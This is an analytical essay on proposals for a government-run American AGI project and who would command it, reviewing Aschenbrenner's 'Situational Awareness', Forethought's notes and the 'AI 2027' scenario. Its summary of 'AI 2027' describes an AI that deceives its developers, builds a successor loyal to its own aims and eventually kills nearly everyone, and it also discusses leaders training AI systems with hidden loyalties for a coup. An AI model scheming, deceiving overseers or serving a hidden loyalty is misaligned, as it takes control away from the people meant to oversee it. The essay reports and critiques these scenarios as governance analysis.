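# Nationalized AGI projects: who would hold control?

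## What is a nationalized AGI project?

A nationalized AGI project is a single, government-directed effort to build artificial intelligence that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Most writing on the subject concerns the United States, where private companies now build the most capable systems. In such a project, the US government would take over those companies, merge them, or have them work on a common plan. "National project" is a safer term, because nationalization strictly means that the state takes ownership of a company, and a government could run an entire AGI project without buying any shares.

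Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe the usual American version: the US government races to develop advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. They contrast it with a "light-touch" world, close to the present one, in which companies lead and the state intervenes little. (They think both are unacceptably dangerous and would prefer an international halt.)

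### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all intellectual work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) uses nearly the same definition in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. This definition is demanding. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, but that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

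Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. People who write about an "AGI project" often have this later stage in mind. Barnett and Scher think the most worrying dangers arise then, once AI systems surpass humanity in every strategically important activity.

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. The word "lab" is a little misleading, since these are businesses with a very large number of users. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

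A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original. Physical control of an AGI project therefore means control of that file and the data centers able to run it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, a policy research organization, that stopping a determined state from stealing the weights may be impossible without government help. This is one of the more practical arguments for involving the government.

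An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that follows once AI systems do AI research themselves. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and the returns to research effort, which they call *r*, measure whether the growing workforce outpaces that difficulty. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, holds steady at 1, and slows below 1. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed that high after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

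Those conditions are far from certain. There is little data, and a shortage of computing power for experiments might stall the loop. Chan and colleagues think the explosion has not begun, but that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. They also estimate that once AI reaches expert level at AI research, one company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, assuming running costs like today's. This estimate matters more for the question of control, because whoever controls the computers would control that workforce, if it obeys anyone.

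### Why the idea spread in 2024

In 2024, people who worked in or near the frontier labs began to write publicly that AGI might be only a few years off. Readers who accept this soon compare AGI to the atomic bomb and conclude that no government would leave it to private firms, especially while competing with China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published "Situational Awareness" in June. *National Security Case for AI* (2024), a Vanderbilt University paper on publicly provided AI, followed in September, and "Machines of Loving Grace", by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, in October. In November, a congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The best-known scenario, "AI 2027", came out the next spring. The debate continues, with Ackerman calling for a takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) and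 the R Street Institute opposing one in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### From regulation to full ownership

Regulation is the lightest of the many ways a government can involve itself in a company. The company still decides everything the rules don't cover. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government before training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the order didn't specify which tests to run. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and a year later Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary. Regulation can be much stricter. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, reports that in November 2026 Amodei suggested giving the government authority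 to block training or releases, which would let officials veto the central business of a frontier lab.

Under an ordinary contract, the state is a customer, and either side can refuse the other's terms. Anthropic supplied its Claude models for classified government work but ruled out their use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly pushed back, and the two came into open conflict in early 2026.

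A state can become a part-owner of a company by taking a minority stake. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, points to the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel and to reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 percent of its equity.

A company cannot refuse a compelled contract. In March 2020, President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make General Motors accept and prioritize federal ventilator contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the government might use the same method on AI. It would compel the labs to work for its project, then direct scarce computing power there until nobody outside the project had enough for a frontier training run. The result could resemble nationalization even though the companies' ownership would not change. She adds that it is disputed whether this is feasible, especially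 if Congress or the courts do not cooperate.

In a joint venture under state direction, companies pool people and know-how for a purpose the government sets. During the Second World War, for example, American rubber and oil companies shared patents and ran synthetic-rubber plants that the US government had paid for.

Even a forced merger, after which the separate companies no longer exist, does not have to involve public ownership. Britain's Railways Act of 1921 merged about 120 railway companies into four, all of which stayed privately owned.

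Full government ownership is the most extensive form of nationalization. One example is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that has generated electricity in the American South since the 1930s. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, recalls that the carmaker Henry Ford bid for the government's factories and dam on the Tennessee River in 1921, but Congress turned him down. Because the TVA grew out of facilities the government had built itself, it is a model for public ownership but a poor guide to what happens when a government seizes an operating private company.

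The arrangements in this range are not ordered by how much control they give the government. A licensing rule may give it a great deal, while a 5 percent stake may give it none. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay of mid-2026, predicts that the United States will move in stages, with the government first gaining access to what the labs are doing, then attaching conditions to training and release, and then drawing the labs into classified work and allocating capacity to them. The essay treats outright seizure as a last resort, for use after a crisis or after everything else has failed. A national project becomes possible before that point, as soon as the government can set several companies to work on one plan, which compelled contracts might already allow.

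### Ownership and control

A government can direct a company it does not own. In 2026 US officials temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because they believed they knew of a way around its safeguards. Anthropic, a private company, had judged the model ready for release and said the problem was limited. According to the Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business had reportedly raised the alarm, so a supplier that was neither the model's owner nor part of the government had a role in deciding what the public could use. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, has said the administration would probably use export controls again on an AI company that does not "cooperate". Cato is a libertarian institute that looks for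 this kind of overreach, but the threat it reports came from a serving official.

Executives can also go on running a company that the state owns. The US Treasury acquired about 60 percent of General Motors in the summer of 2009, but it left daily business to the managers and voted only on matters such as the election of directors. A few months earlier, when it was only a lender, the government had forced out the company's chief executive.

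Lawyers can also deliberately separate a financial stake from control. Kim mentions nonvoting shares, which entitle the public to profits but give it no say in decisions, and golden shares, which give the government a veto however little of the company it owns. Kalash wants any public stake in an AI company to be passive and held in a separate fund, with capped or suspended votes and no power over the models' outputs. This is partly because Kalash worries that a government will go easy on a firm if it is the firm's shareholder, customer and regulator at once.

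Ownership still matters, because a majority owner can normally replace the directors, and the courts will back that decision. But officials who took over a frontier lab would not understand its systems at first, so they would depend on the people who did.

### Five control decisions

The Cairo Review's answer is to ask about custody of the models, access to them, authority over their release and the last word on their use. The following yardstick is in the same spirit. It is a working tool rather than an established scheme, and it consists of five decisions:

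- Training: who decides what model to train, with how much computing power, and when to stop?
- Use: who decides what the finished model does, and for whom? This includes work inside the project itself.
- Obedience: who decides whom the model obeys when instructions conflict? Developers shape this in training, and some publish the rules they aim for.
- Inspection: who decides which outsiders may examine the models, the records and the staff, including when managers would rather they did not? Chan and colleagues suggest as a pattern the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants.
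- Removal: who decides which people lose their posts, up to and including the person at the top?

The table applies them to a typical frontier lab and to an American nuclear weapons laboratory such as Los Alamos.

| Decision | Frontier lab | Nuclear weapons laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Training (for the laboratory: what to build) | Executives, within the budget that the board and investors allow | The Defense and Energy Departments set requirements, Congress votes the money, the laboratory designs |
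| Use | Executives choose customers and terms, within the law | Only the president can order the use of a weapon |
| Obedience | The company writes the rules; customers adjust the model within them | No real equivalent; coded locks guard against unauthorized use |
| Inspection | Largely people whom the company admits | The Energy Department, congressional committees, federal auditors and an independent safety board |
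| Removal | The board can dismiss the chief executive | A contractor employs the director; the Energy Department can replace the contractor |

The federal government owns the Los Alamos site, but a private consortium runs it day to day. The laboratory belongs to a chain of command, an order of people entitled to give and receive binding instructions, with the president at the top. Within that chain, the physicists who design a warhead cannot use it, and a separate group of officers would launch it.

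In the frontier lab, one management team makes the first three decisions and much of the fourth. The obvious check on that team is removal, which is strong on paper. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The yardstick therefore has to cover practical power as well as formal rights, because an organization may not accept a dismissal that its board is entitled to make.

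A national project could copy the laboratory's arrangements for funding, inspection and appointments, but two of the five decisions, obedience and use, would be harder to copy. Obedience has no nuclear precedent, because nobody has to decide whether a warhead should follow the president or the law when the two conflict. Use is difficult because a warhead passes from the laboratory into military custody, which separates the builder from the user, whereas AI companies first use new models in their own research, as Chan and colleagues point out. A great deal could happen at that stage without anyone outside seeing it.

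## Who would command the project in Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" is one of the earliest well-known predictions of an American AGI project. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could keep control of AI systems smarter than themselves. By the time he published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). Most of the 165-page work deals with technology, security and China. He argues for a government project in a single chapter, *IV. The Project*, where he is much clearer about who should not command superintelligence than about who should.

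### A government project by 2027 or 2028

Aschenbrenner expects "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In his timeline, the mood in Washington turns somber around 2026 or 2027, and the project starts between late 2026 and 2028, a period that has only just begun. The intelligence explosion follows in 2028 or 2029, with superintelligence by 2030.

Aschenbrenner expects a shock, rather than reasoning about trends, to push officials toward a government project. He compares this to the spring of 2020, when almost nobody in authority took the growth of Covid infections seriously, and then within weeks the country shut down and Congress appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. For AI, the shock might be a system that helps novices make biological weapons or breaks into critical infrastructure by itself, or the discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated the labs. He expects the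 government to act late and clumsily, as it did with the atomic bomb. If he is right, officials would have to improvise the chain of command during an emergency.

Aschenbrenner expects a looser arrangement than the word "nationalization" suggests. Researchers might end up on the military's payroll, but he thinks the Defense Department would more likely deal with the labs much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs, the cloud-computing companies and the government could form a joint venture. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), a reference to the safety commitments that AI companies made under White House pressure in 2023. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the country would build them a trillion-dollar computing cluster. He concedes in a footnote that private companies would have an unusually large role for a project building a weapon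 of mass destruction. Companies make components for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one.

The comparison with Boeing leaves open who would be in charge. In an interview that same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he could accept a rule that labs consult the president's national security adviser before a large training run, but would worry about a project inside the military. Aschenbrenner replied by asking whether Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's secretive aircraft division, is part of the US military, and added, "They call the shots," presumably meaning that the military does. But a contractor keeps the engineers who understand the product, and when an AI system changes every few weeks, the customer may struggle even to specify what it wants.

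Patel also asked who would make the risky technical decisions in a big training run once three rival teams had merged. Aschenbrenner pointed out that Google had merged its two AI groups, Brain and DeepMind, messily but without disaster. That is decent evidence that merged teams can work together, but little evidence about who would have authority over them, because both groups already belonged to Google, under one chief executive.

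### Why he wants the government involved

Aschenbrenner's main reason for government control is espionage, which he thinks is nearly sufficient by itself. He doubts that a private company could protect the weights of a superintelligent system once Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority. Preventing the theft would subject staff to extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside a sealed facility for classified material, and less freedom to leave.

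This argument supports government guards more directly than government command, because the government could protect a lab without running it. The difference may be small in practice, though. Aschenbrenner told Patel that intelligence agencies running the labs' security would already be "controlling access to everything". Regardless of the contract's terms, whoever decides who may enter the building and log in to the model has some influence over the model's use and inspection.

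On safety, Aschenbrenner argues that companies that fear each other will rush through the intelligence explosion, whereas a merged effort could spend part of its lead over China on getting the systems under control. He thinks regulation is too slow for this period. As an example, he imagines a day when tests of the newest system come back ambiguous, some people want to delay the next training run by three months, and intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He wants a chain of command serious enough to make such a decision, though he admits that he isn't confident a government would be competent at it. He does not say whether the president, a general or the project's scientific director would decide.

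Aschenbrenner wants the project to outpace authoritarian states, build defenses against new kinds of weapons, and then enforce a nonproliferation regime on everyone else. Most of these are tasks only governments can do. They would also put the project at the center of American foreign policy, so a president could hardly stay out of it.

### The argument from institutions

Aschenbrenner's case for state command, as opposed to state help, starts from the claim that superintelligence will be a weapon and, at least at first, the most powerful one. He defends this in an earlier chapter of "Situational Awareness", *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, using the example of the 1991 Gulf War. A coalition whose technology was 20 or 30 years ahead beat Iraq's large army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition dead against Iraqi losses of 20,000 to 50,000. If AI compresses decades of military research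 into a few years, a lead of one to three years in AI could be worth as much as the coalition's lead. He thinks such a lead might even allow an attacker to disable a rival's nuclear forces.

Democracies put weapons under elected governments, and no country keeps nuclear weapons in check by giving several companies their own arsenals. Aschenbrenner considers it a great achievement that the government has "the biggest guns". He compares this to the *Landfrieden* of the Holy Roman Empire, a public peace under which towns took their disputes to court instead of fighting.

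Leaving superintelligence in private hands would abandon that principle. Because training clusters will cost hundreds of billions of dollars, Aschenbrenner expects only two or three serious competitors. One of them may be six months ahead, and its chief executive could then plausibly overthrow the government. Aschenbrenner also says the labs' internal controls are so weak that an unvetted employee might do serious harm unnoticed.

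Aschenbrenner's last step is to compare track records. He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted institutions that had survived over newly designed ones. He argues that the US Constitution, the courts, Congress and norms such as generals' refusal to follow illegal orders have held for more than two hundred years, while the labs' special governance structures collapsed at their first test, evidently a reference to OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman, which was reversed. He concludes that only the government's chain of command has proved itself, and that the radical proposal is to rely on a chief executive to be a benevolent dictator.

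This argument works well against giving control to chief executives, but less well in favor of giving it to officials, as Patel's objections show. Patel said that a balance between public and private power has held for hundreds of years. Aschenbrenner answered that it held because the government was always the better armed side. Both descriptions fit the history, but the United States has never had a government that was both the best armed party and the only owner of the most productive technology, so we can't infer from its record how such a government would behave.

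Patel also thinks that American institutions have come close to breaking several times, and that most countries have been much less lucky. He reasons that two centuries without a dictator don't prove the risk was low, just as eighty years without nuclear war don't. He said he would be very worried if Altman or Anthropic's Dario Amodei had a year's lead in superintelligence, and equally worried if Donald Trump did. Aschenbrenner argues in the chapter that the country will need the government whichever administration is in office. That is consistent, but his case then has to rest entirely on the checks around the president.

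### Limits on the people in charge

Aschenbrenner briefly lists some checks. Congress would have to take part, both because the project needs trillions of dollars and to provide checks and balances. In a footnote, he notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the AGI project's key officials. Speaking to Patel, he also named the courts, the different factions within the government, and the First Amendment.

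Allies would be a further check. Aschenbrenner's model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their atomic research and promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Britain would join through DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea through the chip supply chain.

The table sets his proposals against the five control decisions.

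| Decision | What Aschenbrenner proposes | What he leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A "sane chain of command" weighs safety against the race | Who is at the top of it |
| Use | Military uses stay with the government; companies pursue civilian uses later | Who declares the dangerous period over |
| Obedience | AI systems follow the Constitution | Who trains this in, and whose reading counts |
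| Inspection | Congress, the courts and allies act as checks | Which of them may examine the models and records |
| Removal | The Senate confirms key officials | Who can dismiss them |

Presidents can usually dismiss executive officials whom the Senate has confirmed, so Senate confirmation would protect the country from an unsuitable director better than from a president who wanted a more pliable one. Control of the budget is a stronger check before the cluster is built than after the machines are running and doing valuable work. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises the question of what would stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks once it was powerful enough. The Quebec Agreement is a discouraging example for allies. Congress, which knew nothing of the pact,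 passed a law in 1946 that cut Britain off from American atomic research.

Aschenbrenner is also vague about the return to civilian life. He expects the companies to go back to ordinary markets after the emergency, as Boeing did when it used what it had learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. Patel wondered what everyone else would have to offer by then, since the government and its contractors would own the robots, the factories and decades of new science, and would need nothing from the public. Aschenbrenner said that economic distribution was a separate issue, that he didn't know, and that it would "be rough". The issue isn't entirely separate, because a government that no longer depends on its citizens' work and taxes has one less reason to listen to them.

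Aschenbrenner acknowledges this gap. He asks how the checks and balances will work and what a sane chain of command looks like, and writes that scarcely anyone has tried to figure it out. But he uses the footnote to that remark to ask people who study American research institutions how to make the project effective, which is a different problem. Solving it first could make the problem of command worse.

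"Situational Awareness" never names an office that would run the project. Aschenbrenner writes only that whoever "they" put in charge will have a very hard task, beside a photograph of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, and Leslie Groves, the general he reported to. In the closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner adds that he probably knows everyone who could plausibly run it, either personally or through one mutual acquaintance. So he seems to expect a leader from the small world of AI research, or someone close to it. Such a leader would help officials understand the systems they had taken over, but would leave them dependent on the same few people as before.

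### Would officials still need anyone's cooperation?

The most serious difficulty is that AI could weaken one of the checks on government that Aschenbrenner lists, generals who refuse illegal orders. Their refusal matters because a president who wants to use force needs people to apply it. But Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote that lab chief executives, who might be able to overthrow the government, would not need their employees' help because AI would have replaced most of those employees by then. If AI can do the work of a lab's staff, it can presumably do much of the work of an army and a civil service too, so a president would not need willing subordinates either.

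The "Situational Awareness" chapter on the free world describes a dictatorship with millions of robotic police, AI systems that assess every citizen for disloyalty, and an army programmed to obey a single leader, who would no longer have to fear coups or popular revolts. The description could also fit an elected leader or one outside China. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone who holds superintelligence will find it hard to resist the "terrible temptation" to crush opposition. He hopes the United States can rely on the wisdom of the Constitution's framers to guard against this.

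Later work takes up this point. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Forethought's researchers argue that military and government leaders could replace human personnel with AI systems loyal to them alone, and would then not need human supporters for a coup. A summary of the work, *AI-enabled coups*, lists heads of state and military officials alongside the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to attempt one. *Liberty by Design Up to Speed Version* similarly warns against automating the military and the executive branch without strengthening the checks on them at the same time.

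Aschenbrenner does not discuss one implication of the OpenAI board's failure. The staff's threat to leave worked because the company could not do without them, and employees can use the same leverage against a bad leader as against a good board. Automating their work removes this leverage, in a ministry as much as in a company.

Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons. The US military could already kill nearly every civilian in the country or seize power, he writes, and it has done neither. When Patel objected that armed resistance had been hard to defeat in Vietnam and Afghanistan, Aschenbrenner said the government could use nuclear weapons on the whole country. But nobody who wanted to rule the country would do that, because nuclear weapons are nearly useless for governing a population. Robotic police would be very good at it, so the long record of American restraint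 with nuclear weapons is weak evidence about restraint with superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner's best reply is the one he gave Patel: "You program AIs to follow the constitution." Armed forces are compatible with democracy because officers must not carry out unlawful orders, and AI systems could have the same rule. They might even follow it more reliably. A general may obey an unlawful order out of fear or ambition, or because he believes what the president tells him, but every copy of a well-built AI would refuse every time. Aschenbrenner could also argue that a lab could automate a few thousand jobs long before the Pentagon replaced more than a million people in uniform, so for some years the government would keep human checks that a lab had already lost.

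The point about timing seems to me only a partial defense if the worry is the project itself, because AI would replace the project's own staff first, just as it would in a private lab.

Under the timing argument, the country is therefore protected from a coup by the army for longer than from a coup by the project's leaders.

Programming AI to follow the Constitution is the more promising idea, but it assumes that someone solves alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and discussed a draft of his review with Aschenbrenner, reports in *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions* that both think everyone loses if nobody properly solves alignment. But Mowshowitz thinks Aschenbrenner is far too hopeful about the odds of solving it.

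Even if alignment works perfectly, an AI system gets its convictions from the project that trains it, whereas a general forms his over a career that no single president controls. The same team could train another version without the constitutional rule and use it where no inspector looks. The Constitution also leaves many cases unsettled. Presidents and Congress have argued over war powers since the founding, and courts can take years to decide, while the AI would have to obey, refuse or wait in the meantime. The reply therefore requires someone outside the chain of command who can check what the project has trained its systems to do, and Aschenbrenner does not say who that would be.

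### Is the project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner might answer that these worries concern the quality of the project, not whether it will happen. He says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". In his view, the government project is coming whether or not anyone likes it, and the open questions are when it starts, which allies join and how competent it is. The same chapter also contains a good deal of advocacy, including his claim that the project is the only sane option, but that doesn't make his forecast wrong.

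The forecast can be modest or bold, depending on what counts as the project. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he could not imagine a world in which the government stayed out, and that intelligence agencies would at the very least run the labs' security. Few people would dispute that. A merger of all the leading labs is a much stronger prediction, and evidence of government involvement alone does not support it. Patel offered one anecdote in favor of the stronger prediction. Policy people in Washington had told him that nationalization was legally very difficult, but when he asked whether the obstacles would hold for superintelligence, they guessed that the government would nationalize it anyway.

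In an appendix to its note on a single Western project, Forethought answers three arguments that such a project is inevitable. One is that training runs may become so expensive that the market has room for only one developer. Forethought replies that rising costs suggest fewer projects, but not necessarily only one. If a training program costs *C* and the market for AGI yields revenue *R*, two developers that split the market earn *R*/2 each, and both can cover their costs as long as *R* is more than 2*C*. (This assumes that competition does not lower prices. It usually does, so the real threshold is probably higher.) Rivals may also innovate more than a monopolist would, and antitrust law discourages monopoly.

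Another argument is that the leading developer will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all rivals combined, once its AI systems start improving themselves. Forethought takes this danger seriously but thinks governments could prevent it. Outsiders could oversee how the leader trains and uses its systems. The law could require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), which would cap its lead. Forethought believes these measures could make the risk very low if governments implement them well. They would also give the government a great deal of power over the leading company, because an authority that can force the sale of weights controls something close to the company's main asset. Even if several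 companies survived, officials could end up with much of the control that Aschenbrenner predicts.

The remaining argument is national security. Forethought agrees that the US government will want to be heavily involved, but says it could do this through defense contracting and public-private partnerships, without a single project. Aschenbrenner expects almost exactly these forms, but he and Forethought differ over whether the contractors stay separate and keep competing. Forethought calls its paper a rough research note, admits that its writers are not very close to the US government, and still considers centralization plausible.

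The history of other technologies gives a different reason for doubt. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, steel and computing, yet the United States never gathered its electrical engineers at a secret site. The government mostly buys these things as a customer. It can leave the early stages of production open and guard only the last few steps, which turn ordinary materials into a stealth bomber. The same approach might work for AGI if armed forces must combine a general model with secret data, special tools and hardware before it becomes dangerous. But if the model can design the weapon and plan the attack by itself, the government has to guard the weights. Aschenbrenner's superintelligence is clearly the second kind. A thief can also copy weights but not a power station, so the comparison with electricity is weakest on theft, the issue that matters most to him.

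Mowshowitz is less sure than Aschenbrenner that officials will recognize the importance of AGI in time to act, or that their actions will be effective if they do. He also notes that without a rapid acceleration of AI research, the case for the project would collapse and the government would not attempt it.

### Could the forecast help to cause the project?

A more hostile criticism is that Aschenbrenner's forecast makes the outcome it predicts more likely. The argument draws on securitization theory, from international relations, which holds that something becomes a security issue only when somebody with authority declares a threat to survival and the relevant audience accepts the claim. Measures that would normally be out of the question then start to look necessary. In his 2023 doctoral thesis, the political scientist Nathan Sears applied the theory to ten threats to humanity, including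 nuclear weapons and climate change. He found that the great powers tended to fail when they treated a threat as a matter of national survival instead of a danger to everyone. Critics say Aschenbrenner does the same with AI by presenting China as the threat and the United States as the thing to protect, from which a secret national project follows almost automatically.

Kannegieter (2024) makes a related complaint without the theory in *AI Timelines and National Security*, a Lawfare article. He argues that leaders who believe a contest for survival will end within a few years can rationalize almost anything, including nationalizing labs. He cites the red scares and the domino theory, which helped take the United States into Vietnam. He also mentions Aschenbrenner's investment fund, which stands to gain if people believe that AGI is near. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't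 make the forecast wrong.

Kannegieter's case relies on the claim that the stakes are false or at least distant, and his technical evidence is now outdated. He cited abstract puzzles called ARC, on which the best model then scored 43 percent. Months later, in December 2024, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with much more computing power. His point about what frightened leaders may do does not depend on such scores, and it may matter more if AGI is close.

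Aschenbrenner dismisses the alternatives quickly, which gives the critics some help. He writes that calls for an indefinite pause are "clearly not the way", and he considers a safety treaty with China fanciful because each side would fear that the other was about to break out and race ahead. That fear depends partly on what each government thinks it would gain by winning, and forecasts like his influence that judgment. Mowshowitz makes much the same point, complaining that Aschenbrenner's reasoning leaves no room to ask whether it is itself a cause of the race.

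The claim that the project is inevitable also affects advice about when to start it. Aschenbrenner reasons that if the project is coming anyway, "earlier seems better", because officials will need a couple of years to secure the labs and learn the subject. Forethought agrees that an inevitable project should start early, but rejects the claim that it is inevitable. Patel argued that the government should wait until it knows how fast AI is advancing, because nationalization is hard to undo. Someone who believes the project is inevitable has little reason to wait, and may push for a project that would otherwise never have started.

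There is not much evidence that the forecast has had this effect. A congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" five months after Aschenbrenner published, but the timing doesn't show that he influenced it. His vocabulary, or something close to it, has certainly spread in military circles. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, calls for a new philosophy of war so that the "Free World" can win the race to AGI. That phrase has been part of American foreign policy for eighty years, however, so it may not have come from Aschenbrenner.

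Aschenbrenner's own history of the atomic bomb is perhaps the best guide to how much a forecast can do. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted the letter that Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. It helped start the American effort, but at first it produced only an advisory committee and about $6,000 for Enrico Fermi's research. The full project began in December 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible and the Americans had ignored their report for months. On that precedent, alarming results from the AI systems themselves would do more than any essay to bring about a national project, while essays would shape which options officials considered when the results arrived.

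## Who is in charge in the other scenarios and proposals?

Officials looking for ready-made options in such a crisis would find several besides Aschenbrenner's: a scenario, a recommendation to Congress, a few fairly detailed designs, and a growing number of essays for and against public ownership. Most of the writers are clear about who should pay for the project and who should build it, but they say much less about whom the AI should obey or who could dismiss the people running it. "AI 2027" covers those last two questions in the most detail, though it is fiction.

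### "AI 2027": a committee takes charge

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published "AI 2027" in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It is a forecast told as a month-by-month story about an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It draws on tabletop exercises in which people played the governments and companies. The decisive events happen in 2027 and 2028, so nobody can check them yet.

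The government never formally takes over OpenBrain. In late 2026 the Defense Department buys the company's help with cyber operations, data analysis and research. In early 2027 OpenBrain shows officials a new model, Agent-2, mainly because the executive branch is almost the only body that could still stop the company. Chinese spies soon steal the model's weights, and the White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. By May, people working on the most advanced models need security clearances. OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, as well as some employees who sympathize with AI safety and might become whistleblowers. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only outside release as deployment, so the institute doesn't see models used only inside the company.

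This is close to Aschenbrenner's prediction that espionage would bring the government in. It also shows that security measures can have large effects before any official has a say over training. Vetting determines who is still on the project when the hard choices are made, and in the story it removes some of the people most likely to object.

By the summer, AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research. In September the staff find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is pursuing aims of its own, and in October somebody leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*. After the uproar, the White House expands its contract with the company and sets up an Oversight Committee that includes company leaders and several government representatives. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest.

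That retreat is hard to reconcile with the rest of the story. Most of OpenBrain's human researchers have had nothing useful to contribute since June, so they no longer have the leverage that OpenAI's staff had in 2023. A panicking White House might still fear bad publicity, or what angry experts would tell the newspapers. But if automation is as advanced as the story describes, a determined government should have found it much easier to remove the chief executive in October 2027 than a year earlier.

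The committee then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while the evidence against it is inconclusive. The story splits here into two endings.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims rather than the company's. The humans stay formally in charge, but Agent-5's advice is so good that they come to depend on it and approve more and more of what it proposes. Later the American and Chinese systems build a joint successor, supposedly to enforce a peace treaty, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone. By the end, no human makes any of the five control decisions. Humans lose control without anyone amending a contract or dismissing an official, because the committee keeps its authority but can no longer judge the advice it gets.

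In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, obtains proof that it has been deceiving its developers, and shuts it down. OpenBrain then builds less capable systems whose reasoning people can read. This slows the company down, but the government still wants to stay ahead of China. So the president uses the Defense Production Act to effectively close the AGI projects of the five leading American rivals and have most of their computers sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. The extra computing power helps make up for the lost time. A government that slows its leading company without slowing China has an obvious reason to give that company its rivals' computers.

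The merged project now has AI systems that follow orders, but OpenBrain's Spec, the document that sets out how its AI should behave, is vague about whose orders. It seems to imply a chain of command that ends with the company's leaders. Some of the people in charge fantasize about taking over the world, and they could do it secretly by training the AI systems to have a hidden loyalty to them. Nobody does, and the committee allows a mostly fair presidential election in 2028, which the vice president wins. Some years later the AI systems help to overthrow the Chinese Communist Party, and a world government forms under the United Nations name, though the United States obviously controls it.

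In a note to the ending, Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that the Oversight Committee holds the hard power but refrains from interfering much in democratic politics, and that this cannot last. Either the committee gives up its power, or it uses the AI systems to subvert democracy, perhaps after some members have purged others. Congress could demand control, but it could do little if every AI system in the government, the economy and the armed forces opposed it. Its best chance is a split in the committee, because then neither faction could turn all the systems against Congress.

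Even in the happier ending, American democracy survives because the members of one committee happen to disagree or be decent. The scenario acknowledges this openly, but it includes no rule that would make that outcome more likely, such as fixed terms or an outside body with the power to dismiss committee members. A committee is better than a single chief executive, since a conspirator has to worry that a colleague will go to the press. But company leaders and presidential appointees could find that they want the same thing.

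### China's version, and what it does for its leader

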